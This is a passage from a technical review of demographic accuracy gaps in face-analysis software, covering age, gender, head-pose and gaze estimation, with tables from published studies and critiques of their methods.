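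Training on more collections can also reduce accuracy on the one the user cares about. Athar and colleagues fine-tuned one version of SwinAge on the Aadhaar photographs and six public collections. Its MAE on the Aadhaar photographs was 3.47 years, compared with 2.94 for the version trained on them alone, and on MORPH it was 2.15 years instead of 1.57. They suggest that varied public pictures conflict with the controlled conditions of an enrolment office. Training on the mixture was still far better than not training on the Aadhaar photographs at all. SwinFace, the model they built SwinAge from, had an MAE of 6.99 years on them before retraining.

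### Gender errors by group on new photographs

Kärkkäinen and Joo trained the same network separately on FairFace, UTKFace, LFWA+ (newspaper pictures) and CelebA (pictures of celebrities, with more women than men). They tested each version on 21,000 faces from other sources: tweets sent from France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, news photographs, and pictures of protests. For eight groups of people, the table shows the percentage whose gender each version classified correctly.

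| Correct (%) | Trained on FairFace | Trained on UTKFace | Trained on LFWA+ | Trained on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 95.4 | 86.4 | 68.0 | 95.8 |
| White men | 96.7 | 92.6 | 94.6 | 82.9 |
| Black women | 91.7 | 79.5 | 43.2 | 91.9 |
| Black men | 95.8 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 81.9 |
| East Asian women | 93.9 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 93.9 |
| East Asian men | 87.3 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 65.3 |
| Middle Eastern women | 94.6 | 73.0 | 63.5 | 87.4 |
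| Middle Eastern men | 99.1 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 92.4 |

Whether a model was more accurate for women or men depended on its training collection. Among Black people, the LFWA+ model was 54 percentage points less accurate for women than for men, while the CelebA model was 10 points more accurate for women. All four models were tested on the same photographs with the same labels, so the photographs alone cannot explain the reversal. The highest error rate for any group was 57% for the LFWA+ model (Black women), 35% for CelebA (East Asian men), 27% for UTKFace (Middle Eastern women) and 13% for FairFace (East Asian men).

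The number of training images does not explain FairFace's lead. A model trained on only 9,000 FairFace images classified 92.6% of all the test faces correctly, compared with 90.4% for the UTKFace model and 87.0% for the model trained on about 200,000 CelebA images. However, FairFace's labels may have given its model an advantage, because online workers labelled both FairFace and the new test photographs, and the model had learned to reproduce such workers' judgements. This matters more for age, where people's guesses vary, than for gender.

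The FairFace model chose the right age band for 53.6% of the test faces and the UTKFace model for 31.4%. Accuracy varied much more between ages than between races. The UTKFace model was right for 54% of children under 10 but only 11% of people aged 30 to 49, while its accuracy across racial groups ranged from 30% to 34%. The FairFace model was more accurate for every racial group, but its accuracy varied more between them, from 50% for Middle Eastern people to 60% for East Asian people.

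Kärkkäinen and Joo also tested each model on the collections used to train the others, and reported accuracy separately for White and non-White people. When the gender model trained on UTKFace was tested on FairFace instead, its accuracy fell from 93.5% to 86.0% for White people and from 92.5% to 82.3% for non-White people, so the gap grew from 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points. The gap for the model trained on LFWA+ shrank from 3.6 points to 2.3 on FairFace, but only because accuracy fell more for White people (from 93.0% to 76.1%) than for non-White people (from 89.4% to 73.8%).

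The racial labels in such comparisons also contain errors. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, checked the FairFace classifier on other collections before using it to study computer-generated faces. It identified gender correctly for 97% of faces in a set of portraits, but it recognised Latino and Indian faces so poorly that the researchers merged those two groups with the Middle Eastern group. Nineteen human volunteers also confused the three groups. An accuracy figure for "Latino women" therefore applies to people whom online workers judged to be Latino women.

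### Skin type and lighting in Casual Conversations

In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues introduced the first Casual Conversations video collection and used it to test three existing age and gender models. The collection's licence forbids training models on its labels. Eight annotators judged each person's Fitzpatrick skin type, and the researchers marked the videos recorded in dim light. For most of their tests, they chose two videos of each person, one bright and one dark when both existed.

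They reported precision, the share of people given a label for whom that label is correct. The table shows the results for LightFace, the most accurate of the three models.

| Precision (%) | Type I (lightest) | Type II | Type III | Type IV | Type V | Type VI (darkest) | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age band | 46.5 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| Gender | 55.7 | 62.4 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 44.3 | 43.9 |

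For age, LightFace did worst on the lightest skin type, while the other two models did worst on the darkest. Lighting made little difference, as precision in dim and bright videos differed by no more than about two percentage points for all three models and both tasks. Hazirbas and colleagues did not analyze skin type and lighting together, so they could not see whether dim light affected precision more for people with dark skin.

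The gender figures seem to show a drop of about 20 points for the two darkest skin types, which Hazirbas and colleagues interpret as bias towards lighter skin. The drop may come mostly from their averaging method, which they do not explain. LightFace's gender precision was 44.1% overall but 44.3%, 45.4% and 59.9% for the three age groups, and a simple share of correct answers cannot be lower overall than in every group.

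A likely explanation for the lower gender precision on skin types V and VI is the third gender category, "Other", which about three participants chose and the models never output. If the researchers averaged precision over the categories present in each group and counted "Other" as zero, a single person who chose it would reduce the group's figure by a third. Reducing 62% by a third gives 41%, almost exactly the figure for types V and VI. If this happened, LightFace's gender precision was about the same for dark skin as for types II to IV. The result is therefore much weaker evidence of a skin-tone gap than the audits by Buolamwini and Gebru.

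### Men, women and manual review

Age models often make larger errors on women. Researchers who use MORPH tend to attribute this to the shortage of women in the collection, where about 85% of the images show men. In *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images*, the MAE on MORPH was about 24% lower for men than for women. Athar and colleagues found a similar gap on MORPH with their combined model, whose MAE was 2.05 years for men and 2.74 for women. Both papers attribute the gap to the collection's imbalance.

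The shortage of women is probably only part of the explanation. The Aadhaar test set has almost equal numbers of men and women, but the MAE was still 10% lower for men, at 2.79 years compared with 3.10 for women. The difference was largest between ages 15 and 20, close to the age at which people gain adult rights. Athar and colleagues mention make-up and styling as possible reasons but did not test them.

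Athar and colleagues would judge fairness by who is sent to manual review rather than by the gap in years. In their proposed process, SwinAge never rejects anyone. An operator reviews the case if the estimated and declared ages fall clearly on opposite sides of a legal threshold. The applicant is told about the check and can contest it, and enrolment continues in the meantime. People who are wrongly flagged are harmed by the delay and suspicion.

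The number of people reviewed depends heavily on the margin that triggers a review. If the operator reviewed every case in which the two ages differed by at least 5 years, it would review 19.5% of the test photographs. With a margin of 10 years the share would be 1.5%, and with 15 years 0.2%. If errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, with MAEs of 2.79 years for men and 3.10 years for women, a 10-year margin would flag about 0.4% of men and 1.0% of women. The real share of 1.5% is higher than both, so the ratio between them is only an illustration. Athar and colleagues publish the MAE for each sex but not the review rates, so the comparison they recommend has not yet been made for Aadhaar.

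### Vision-language models

General-purpose models need no special training to estimate age, so every face collection is in principle new to them. Athar and colleagues tested their three models on the public collections as well as on Aadhaar. The best, Google's Gemma-4-31B, had an MAE of 4.53 years on MORPH, 5.03 on UTKFace and 6.65 on AgeDB. In Paplhám and Franc's tests, the best standard network not trained on the collection being tested had errors of 4.83, 5.74 and 6.61 years respectively. The general-purpose model was therefore about as accurate as a specialised one on an unfamiliar collection, though the two teams did not use exactly the same test images. Athar and colleagues did not break down these models' results by demographic group.

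*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) does break down its results, but only by age band. Elobaid tested four models on pictures from both Casual Conversations collections, with 120 people in each group, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within five years. On the first collection, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 55% of people aged 18 to 29 and 40% of those 70 or over. Three smaller open models were right for 8% to 32% of the oldest group.

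The pattern changed on the second collection, where Gemini was right for 88% of people aged 18 to 29 but only 40% of those in their thirties. Gemma 3n, a small model, was right for 97.5% of the youngest group by predicting "20" for nearly all of them. It also predicted "20" for half of the people in their thirties.

Gender accuracy was more stable for most of the models. Gemini, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Omni were right for at least 94% of people in both collections. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 95% on the first collection to 49% on the second, no better than guessing. It was slightly more accurate for men than for women on the first collection (97.5% and 93.3%) but clearly less accurate for men on the second (42.5% and 55.0%).

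*VLAgeBench* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.2 Vision on UTKFace and FG-NET and reported demographic bias in all three, along with sensitivity to the wording of the request. Newer models have since replaced all three. Models tested on old public collections may also have been trained on the same pictures. Elobaid suspected this kind of overlap in the speech part of the study, where three models correctly identified the language of every clip from a public collection.

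### Several causes change together

The racial accuracy gap of the gender model trained on UTKFace grew from 1.0 points on UTKFace to 3.7 points on FairFace, but the two collections differ in at least three ways. FairFace includes many Latino, Middle Eastern and South-East Asian people, whom UTKFace does not label as separate groups. Its faces can be as small as 50 by 50 pixels, and different people labelled the two collections. The test does not show how much each difference contributed to the extra 2.7 points. NIST's matched photographs avoid part of this problem because they compare images of the same people.

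Labels and image quality can also each have large effects. Paplhám and Franc trained the same network on IMDB-WIKI twice, once with each of the two cleaning teams' labels. The MAE on FG-NET was 10.3 years with the first set of labels and 6.1 with the second. The second set gave slightly worse results on AFAD and MORPH.

Reducing the resolution of the images from 256 to 64 pixels on each side also raised the MAE, by 0.2 years on AFAD and by 2.6 years on AgeDB. If a group's photographs come mostly from one source, the effect of lower resolution could therefore be mistaken for a difference between groups of people.

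Few papers provide the figures needed to study these questions. Paplhám and Franc tested models on seven collections but published only the average error on each. One of the collections, MORPH, records sex and race, so they could have reported the error for each group. The model trained on AFAD had an average error of 6.8 years on MORPH, but the published results don't show whether the error was the same for Black and White people.

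## Head pose estimation across gender and ethnicity

Head-pose labels should be easier to compare between photo collections than age and gender labels, because an angle means the same for everyone. But people judge angles poorly by eye, so dataset creators have to measure or calculate them, and a common method for ordinary photographs relies on assumptions about the shape of the face. Published comparisons of pose errors between demographic groups seem to be scarce, and a benchmark for training on one gender and testing on the other includes only 20 people.

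### How collections record head angles

Biwi Kinect, which Gabriele Fanelli and colleagues described in 2013, contains about 15,000 video frames of 20 people turning their heads in front of a depth camera. The camera records an ordinary picture and the distance to each point on the face. Software used these distances to build a 3D template of each person's face, then found the position and rotation that best fitted the template to each frame. The yaw, pitch and roll labels come from that rotation. Because the template has the shape of the person's own face, the labels do not depend on a guess about how far the nose sticks out.

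A depth camera cannot help with photographs that already exist. Two widely used collections, 300W-LP for training and AFLW2000 for testing, therefore take their angles from a 3D face model fitted to ordinary photographs. Such a model describes any face as an average face plus a weighted sum of variations:

face shape = average face + β₁ × variation 1 + β₂ × variation 2 + …

The variations are patterns that a statistical method finds in 3D scans of real people, such as a wider jaw or a longer nose. To label a photograph, software adjusts the weights, the expression and the rotation of the head together until the model's landmarks line up with those in the picture, and the resulting rotation becomes the label. 300W-LP contains more than 60,000 pictures, made from a few thousand photographs by using a computer to turn the fitted faces further to the side. An error in a photograph's original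 angle carries over to every picture made from it.

### How an assumed face shape can change the angle

The fit can be inaccurate if the model cannot reproduce the shape of the person's face. Both collections use the Basel Face Model, built from scans of 200 people, most of them European.

As a simplified example with a single landmark, suppose the tip of a person's nose sticks out 18 mm in front of the eyes, but the 3D model assumes 20 mm. When the person turns by 30 degrees, the tip moves sideways by 18 × sin 30°, or 9 mm, relative to the midpoint between the eyes. A 20 mm nose would move that far at about 27 degrees, so the estimated angle is about 3 degrees too small. The error disappears when the person faces the camera, because the tip is then in the middle whatever the nose's length.

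Pitch is not protected in this way. Suppose the tip of a person's nose is 37 mm below the eyes, but the model places it 40 mm below. Even if the person looks straight at the camera, the tip appears 3 mm too high. If the model's nose sticks out 20 mm, tilting its head back by about 8 degrees produces the same shift.

Real fits use dozens of landmarks and can adjust the shape as well as the rotation, so their errors should be much smaller. But the errors would tend to be in the same direction for everyone with that kind of face, so averaging over many photographs would not remove them.

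A test on AFLW2000 could miss this bias. If a network trained on 300W-LP learned to predict 27 degrees for such faces, and the AFLW2000 label was also 27 degrees, the test would show no error. Biwi's labels would reveal the 3-degree underestimate, but Biwi has too few people to compare ethnic groups.

### Errors in 3D face models by age and ethnicity

*Discovering Geometric Biases in 3D Face Reconstruction* (Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 3D face models fit some groups worse than others. It fits the Basel model and the newer FLAME model, which was built from 3,800 scans, to 3D scans of 100 people. Fitting a scan is easier than fitting a photograph because the scan already contains depth, so the remaining errors mostly reflect the limits of the model.

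Shilova and colleagues measured the errors in two ways. The usual measure is the distance between the fitted surface and the real one. Their new measure compares how sharply the two surfaces curve at each point, so it captures details such as folds and creases. When 19 people compared pairs of fitted noses, the curvature measure matched the majority's choice 74% of the time. Three versions of the distance measure matched it between 42% and 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

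Curvature errors increased strongly with age, especially on the cheeks, where the correlation was 0.77 for the Basel model and 0.82 for FLAME. Both models smoothed away the folds and creases of older faces. Five programs that reconstruct a 3D face from a photograph had similar correlations for the cheeks, between 0.69 and 0.80. But Shilova and colleagues found no significant age bias when they used the distance measure.

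The distance measure is probably the more relevant of the two for pose labels, because the labelling software matches the positions of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, and leaving out wrinkles hardly changes those positions. The age result therefore gives little reason to expect wrong angles for older people.

The evidence on ethnicity is weaker but more relevant to head pose. Shilova and colleagues sorted the errors on each person's nose into recurring patterns. White people's errors were spread across several patterns, while those of most African and Asian people fell into one pattern with the Basel model and two with FLAME. In the Basel pattern, the fitted nose had unnatural creases at the sides and a tip that was too round and too high. An error in the height of the nose tip could change the pitch label. But the 100 scans included very few people from any non-White group, and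 Shilova and colleagues call their evidence on ethnicity preliminary.

They measured the shapes of faces, not head angles, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured the effect on pose labels. To do so, researchers could measure the head angles of people from several ethnic groups with a depth camera, estimate the same angles by fitting the Basel model to ordinary pictures, and compare the two sets of angles for each group.

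### Training on one gender and testing on the other

Adachi and colleagues trained separate networks for pitch, roll and yaw on Biwi images of one gender and tested them on the other, which gave six combinations of angle and training gender. They were testing a method for adapting models to new images, but they also reported R² scores for the unadapted networks and for networks they fine-tuned with the correct labels for the target gender.

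| R² score | Women to men, unadapted | Women to men, fine-tuned | Men to women, unadapted | Men to women, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.759 | 0.966 | 0.763 | 0.959 |
| Roll | 0.956 | 0.981 | 0.791 | 0.970 |
| Yaw | 0.481 | 0.804 | 0.485 | 0.811 |

The mean of the six scores was 0.706 without adaptation and 0.915 with fine-tuning. Yaw had by far the lowest scores. If yaw in the test pictures had a standard deviation of 30 degrees, its scores would correspond to a typical (root mean square) error of about 22 degrees without adaptation and 13 degrees after fine-tuning.

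These scores may overstate how badly a pose model trained on one gender works on the other, because the fine-tuned networks used for comparison had learned from the correct angles for the target people. Part of their advantage may come from adapting to those individuals, whatever their gender. Even so, they reached only about 0.81 on yaw, so something besides the change of gender must also have limited the yaw networks. Perhaps the fine-tuning was too brief. Adachi and colleagues adapted models with a single pass through the target images, and may have done the same here.

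The scores also cannot show whether pose software is less accurate for women than for men, because each column comes from different networks tested on different people. If the men turned their heads further than the women, the same error in degrees would give the men a higher R². The scores differed clearly only for roll, where networks trained on women and tested on men scored 0.956, and networks trained on men and tested on women scored 0.791. That difference could reflect the range of head tilts in the recordings rather than the faces.

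### A change of gender is also a change of people

Biwi contains recordings of 14 men and 6 women, and four of these 20 people were recorded twice. A network trained on the men and tested on the women is tested on six people who were not in its training data. It would probably lose some accuracy on six new men too, because 14 people are too few for a network to learn how much faces vary.

The six women may also differ from the men in ways largely unrelated to face shape. Long hair can hide the ears and jaw, which help to show which way a head is turned. People also moved differently during the recordings, so one person may have turned much further than another or combined a turn with a nod. With only six women, one person with an unusual hairstyle or range of movement could change the score noticeably. The thousands of video frames do little to reduce this effect, because frames of the same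 person share the same hair and face.

The benchmark lacks a score for new people of the gender used in training. Adachi and colleagues set aside a fifth of that gender's images for validation, but they chose them at random rather than by person, so the validation images mostly show people who also appear in the training images.

A better control would train a network on seven of the men and test it on the other seven and on the six women. The researchers would choose test frames with the same mix of angles for both groups, measure the error in degrees, and repeat the test with different sets of seven men. If the average yaw error were 10 degrees on new men and 11 on women, most of the difficulty would come from testing on people who were not in the training data. If it were 5 degrees on new men and 11 on women, gender or something associated with it, such as hair, would matter much more.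 Training on women instead would give a less reliable result, because there would be only three women to train on and three to test on.

Researchers could also test whether splitting the 20 people by gender produces an unusually large error. They could train on 14 randomly chosen people and test on the other 6, repeating this for a few hundred of the 38,760 possible divisions, and compare those errors with the error from training on all the men and testing on all the women. If the gender split gave a larger error than nearly all the random splits, the result would be hard to attribute to chance, but the comparison would not show whether face shape or hair length was responsible.

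### Comparisons of pose estimates without true angles

Passport rules require applicants to face the camera, and software can check this before they submit a photograph. In *FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, a talk on NIST's tests of such software, Yang (2025) gives the example of a program that measures a yaw of 20 degrees and tells the person to face forward. If the software overestimated yaw for one group, people in that group would have to retake acceptable photographs more often.

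NIST lists pitch, yaw and roll among the measures that developers most often included in their submitted software, and in 2023 it added test photographs with pitch and yaw angles that people had determined by hand, according to Yang (2023). These photographs can be used to measure pose errors in degrees. In November 2024, NIST added charts by region of birth and sex to its report on this software. The update notice on NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* page does not specify whether the charts cover pose.

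*Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compares scores by age, gender and skin tone for all the quality measures in the international standard for face photographs, including pose. The researchers used open-source software to score four photo collections, and graded skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale, which was designed to cover dark skin better than the Fitzpatrick scale. Pose scores did not differ clearly between groups, and the only two measures that did were both of brightness. Photographs of people with darker skin tended to score lower on these.

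The lack of a clear difference in the pose scores is reassuring, but the errors may still have differed between groups, because Kabbani and colleagues compared the scores each group received without true angles to check them against. If the software added 5 degrees to the yaw of everyone in one group, and people in that group happened to turn their heads 5 degrees less, the two groups would get the same scores.

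Estimates from two commercial products show how much the results can depend on the software. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, investigated why face recognition makes more mistakes on women. One suggestion was that cameras set for the average man's height photograph women at an awkward angle. The researchers used Amazon and Microsoft products to estimate pitch in four collections and found similar distributions for men and women. They also counted the pictures with an estimated pitch within 5 degrees of level, which the table shows as percentages of each collection.

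| Within 5 degrees of level (%) | Amazon, men | Amazon, women | Microsoft, men | Microsoft, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, Black people | 52 | 58 | 44 | 49 |
| MORPH, White people | 57 | 58 | 48 | 47 |
| University of Notre Dame, White people | 47 | 54 | 52 | 63 |
| Asian faces from the web | 17 | 17 | 36 | 29 |

According to Amazon's estimates for the Asian faces, men and women held their heads level equally often, but according to Microsoft's, men did so more often, by 7 percentage points. Both products analysed the same images, so they cannot both be right. After looking at some of the images, Albiero and colleagues judged Microsoft's estimates more accurate. But without measured angles, they could not tell how large either product's errors were, or whether the errors were larger for one gender.

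Tests of related tasks also suggest that pose errors could differ between groups. *FairDeFace*, by Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025), examined software that alters or replaces faces in photographs to protect people's identity. Some of the programs failed on many pictures, especially those of Asian women and Black men, which the researchers attribute to the programs' face detectors. Pose software that starts with a face detector could fail more often for the same groups. *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (2019) compared seven landmark detectors on older adults and found them less accurate for people with dementia than for healthy people. Such errors would affect any program that calculates pose from landmarks.

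### Gaze estimation as the closest evidence

The most direct evidence on how errors in estimated angles vary between ethnic groups comes from gaze estimation, which measures where a person is looking. Gaze depends on the direction of both the head and the eyes. The software reports it as a yaw and a pitch, and the error is the angle between the estimated line of sight and the true one.

Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, trained five existing models on the Gaze360 dataset and tested them on Gaze360 and on GazeCapture, a dataset of pictures people took with phones and tablets. Neither dataset recorded ethnicity or gender, so the researchers labelled each person with the FairFace classifier, and one human annotator corrected obvious mistakes. The table shows the average error in degrees for each of the paper's three ethnic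 labels, Caucasian, Asian and Afro-American.

| Error (degrees) | Gaze360, White | Gaze360, Asian | Gaze360, Black | GazeCapture, White | GazeCapture, Asian | GazeCapture, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| MCGaze | 10.3 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 40.8 | 41.8 | 37.7 |
| L2CS-Net | 10.4 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 19.7 |
| PureGaze | 10.7 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
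| GazeTR | 10.2 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 19.5 | 16.6 | 20.0 |

On Gaze360, all five models had their largest errors on Black people and their smallest on White people. On GazeCapture, four models again had their largest errors on Black people, but MCGaze had its largest on Asian people and its smallest on Black people. That reversal has little practical importance because MCGaze's errors were about 40 degrees, too large for the model to be useful. The results for L2CS-Net and GazeTR are more informative. Both models had larger errors on Asian people than on White people in Gaze360, but larger errors on White people than on Asian people in GazeCapture.

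The size of the gap between Black and White people also changed. For CrossGaze, it grew from 0.8 degrees on Gaze360 to 4.4 on GazeCapture. For GazeTR, it shrank from 1.5 degrees to 0.4, but only because the error rose for both groups and rose more for White people.

Gender gaps were mostly smaller. On Gaze360, all five models had errors 0.2 to 0.8 degrees larger for men than for women. On GazeCapture, errors were larger for women with MCGaze (by 2.5 degrees) and GazeTR (by 0.6), larger for men with PureGaze (by 0.3), and nearly equal with the other two models.

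Akgül and colleagues found that most of the differences between ethnic groups were statistically significant, but they treated every video frame as a separate observation, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The groups may also have faced in different directions. Errors tend to be larger when a head is turned far from the camera, so groups have to be compared at the same angles, but the researchers published only averages over all angles.

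Black people appear in only 7% of the frames in Gaze360, and this scarcity in the training data may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. When Akgül and colleagues duplicated images from the smaller groups until all the groups were equally common, the error of CrossGaze on Black people in Gaze360 rose from 10.7 to 11.5 degrees. They suggest that some groups' pictures may have lower contrast or worse lighting, which duplication cannot fix.

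Head-pose models may not have the same accuracy gaps between groups as gaze models. A gaze model relies on the irises and eyelids, so part of its error may come from differences in the eyes that are irrelevant to head direction. But poor lighting and scarce training images could affect both tasks.

### Driver monitoring and head coverings

Driver-monitoring systems use head pose and gaze to detect when a driver looks away from the road. Akgül and colleagues cite these systems as an example where unequal errors could endanger lives, but they did not test any. Public tests of whether these systems' pose errors differ by ethnicity or skin tone seem to be rare or nonexistent.

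A small error can matter if the system relies on a threshold. Suppose it sounds a warning when a driver's estimated yaw stays above 30 degrees for several seconds. With the same error as in the example of the 18 mm nose, it would estimate a turn of 32 degrees as 28.5 and give no warning. Overestimating yaw would instead cause false alarms when a driver checks a mirror. A test of such a system should therefore report missed warnings and false alarms for each group, as well as the average error in degrees.

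Results from ordinary photographs may not apply to driver monitoring in cars. Many of these systems use infrared cameras with their own light source so they work at night, and skin tones differ less in infrared light than in visible light. Accuracy gaps caused by underexposed skin could therefore be smaller in a car, but those caused by face shape would remain.

Head coverings have received even less attention. A scarf or turban can hide the ears, the hairline and part of the jaw, which may have a larger effect on a network that uses the outline of the head than on one that relies on the eyes, nose and mouth. NIST measured the effect of glasses on age estimates by comparing pictures of the same people with and without them. The same design would work for head coverings if a sensor recorded the true head angle for each picture. It would also avoid the main weakness of the Biwi benchmark, because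 it would compare the same people.

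## Experiments that alter faces, photographs or training data to find causes

A comparison between groups can show that software makes more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, but the photographs of these women may also differ in hair, make-up, age or lighting. To find out which difference causes the errors, researchers have altered one thing at a time in a face, a photograph or a set of training images, and measured how the software's output changed. Most of these experiments tested gender classifiers, face detectors or face recognition, so the evidence on age estimation is less direct.

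### Changing the skin tone in real portraits

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tested whether skin colour itself explained the gap found in *Gender Shades*. They worked at IBM, whose product that audit had criticised. They assembled their own 1,204-picture version of the parliamentary portraits and ran it through IBM's gender classifier, which misclassified 17.5% of darker-skinned women and 1.5% of lighter-skinned women.

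They then changed the brightness of the portraits but not the other colour information, because lighter and darker skin in these pictures differed almost entirely in brightness. One method shifted the brightness by a fixed amount. A slower method, which produced more natural-looking results, reshaped the whole range of brightness values on the skin to match another skin tone. Neither method changed the person's hair or face shape.

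The classifier gives each face a score between 0 (a woman) and 1 (a man), and most scores barely changed. Lightening the skin changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 87% of darker-skinned women with the first method and 77% with the second. Out of 212 women, it corrected the classifier's answer for five with the first method and nine with the second. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter-skinned women produced no new errors with the first method and two with the second. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

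Their result is slightly larger than "minimal" suggests, because nine women out of 212 is about 4 percentage points, so lightening could account for up to a quarter of the 16-point gap. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) reports an effect in the same direction from a larger test on 30,000 celebrity portraits, each edited in four ways. Gender classifiers became less accurate when the skin was lighter, because they labelled more people as women, while changes in hue made little difference. Skin tone therefore seems to influence gender classifiers, but too little to explain most of the gap in the parliamentary portraits.

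### Hair length and generated faces

Muthukumar and colleagues sorted all the women in the portraits by hair length. Twenty-nine of the 33 darker-skinned women they list as misclassified had short hair.

| Women in the portraits | Errors, short hair (%) | Errors, long hair (%) | Share with short hair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned | 25 | 8 | 72 |
| Lighter-skinned | 10 | 0.5 | 46 |

These figures imply an overall error rate of about 20% for darker-skinned women and 5% for lighter-skinned women. If 46% of the darker-skinned women had had short hair, the same share as among the lighter-skinned women, their error rate would have been about 16%. Hair length would then account for about 4 of the 15 percentage points between the groups. This estimate is rough because the table implies a higher error rate for lighter-skinned women than the 1.5% the paper gives elsewhere.

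The researchers also cropped the hair out of the pictures and trained new classifiers on the cropped versions. One misclassified 34% of darker-skinned women and 19% of lighter-skinned women, so a gap can arise even when the pictures show no hair. However, these were different classifiers, so the test does not show whether IBM's product relied on hair. With another classifier, the researchers searched for the smallest part of each picture that still produced the same answer as the whole picture. For women, it was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks. The researchers suggest that the classifier had learned from its training pictures of celebrities to treat make-up as a sign that a person is a woman.

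Hair is difficult to edit in a real photograph, so Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues generated faces for *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). All four researchers had posts at Amazon's cloud division, but they tested two classifiers of their own, trained on CelebA and FairFace, rather than a commercial product.

1. They tested both classifiers on a copy of the parliamentary portraits. Both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had.
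2. They generated 5,000 faces with a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. People rated each face for skin tone, hair length, gender and other attributes, and the researchers calculated which change to the numbers altered each attribute. They adjusted these changes so that, for example, shortening the hair no longer made a face look more masculine.
3. They made 1,000 sets of eight matching faces. Each set combined lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and a male or female appearance.
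4. Five people rated every picture again for each attribute. Their ratings served as the correct labels, because a generated face has no gender of its own. The researchers removed unrealistic or ambiguous faces and children, which left 5,335 pictures.
5. They compared the classifiers' errors on faces with the same gender and hair length but different skin tones.

In this last comparison, skin tone made no consistent difference. Both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with long hair. The researchers then estimated the effect of each attribute while holding the others constant. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age all had significant effects, but skin tone had a negligible one.

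An audit of existing photographs and a test on generated faces can give different results. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 25% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 80% of the darker-skinned women in a photo collection have short hair but only 20% of the lighter-skinned women do, the error rates are 21% for darker-skinned women and 9% for lighter-skinned women. An auditor who compares skin types will find a 12-point gap. In a set of generated faces where half the women of each skin tone have short hair, both rates are 15% and the gap disappears.

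The real portraits do not fit this example completely, because the table above shows a higher error rate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women with the same hair length. The two teams also seem to have defined short hair differently. Muthukumar and colleagues counted almost half of the lighter-skinned women as short-haired, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues counted very few. The remaining gap may come from features that correlate with skin colour among real politicians, such as face shape, make-up or finer differences in hairstyle. Neither experiment contradicts the audit's error rates. Darker-skinned women were still much more likely to be misclassified, but lightening their photographs would seldom have helped.

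### Make-up and age estimates

Make-up and expression can change how old a person looks. In *From Apparent to Real Age*, Clapes, Bilici and colleagues (2018) labelled the roughly 8,000 pictures of APPA-REAL for gender, ethnicity, make-up and expression. They found that some of these attributes were associated with consistent differences between apparent and real age. For example, onlookers tended to overestimate women's ages. Correcting their software's estimates for such patterns made the estimates more accurate. But they compared different people and did not alter any faces, so their study cannot separate the effect of make-up from other differences between people who wear it and people who do not.

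Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues (2019), in *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression*, trained the same network with and without labels for each person's gender, race, make-up and happiness. The labels reduced its MAE for real age from 7.91 to 7.78 years. This average improvement is small, but the improvement could be larger for a particular group, such as young women wearing heavy make-up.

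A better way to test the effect of make-up is to photograph the same person with and without it. Scientific American's *makeup makes older faces look younger and younger faces look older* describes an experiment with 32 women aged about 20, 30, 40 or 50. A professional applied the make-up, and the researchers carefully controlled the camera and lighting. When 132 other women guessed their ages, make-up made the 20-year-olds look older and the middle-aged women look younger, but made no difference at 30. If software responds as people do, make-up would raise the false positive rate for teenage girls in an age check and lower the age estimates for older women. These opposite effects could largely cancel out in an average over all ages.

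In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) found that simple changes to appearance also affected age-checking software, and did so more for women than for men.

### Damaged photographs and face detection

If the software fails to detect a person's face, that person gets no estimate. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) tested face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on 66,662 photographs from four public collections. They damaged each photograph in 15 ways, including random noise, blur and artificial snow, at five levels of severity. They counted an error when the detector found a different number of faces in the damaged photograph than in the original.

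On the Casual Conversations pictures, the detectors' average error rate was 9.7% for darker-skinned people and 8.5% for lighter-skinned people. It was 9.6% for men and 8.9% for women. The gap between skin tones was widest among men aged 19 to 45, where the detectors made 35% more errors on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Older people had higher error rates in all four collections.

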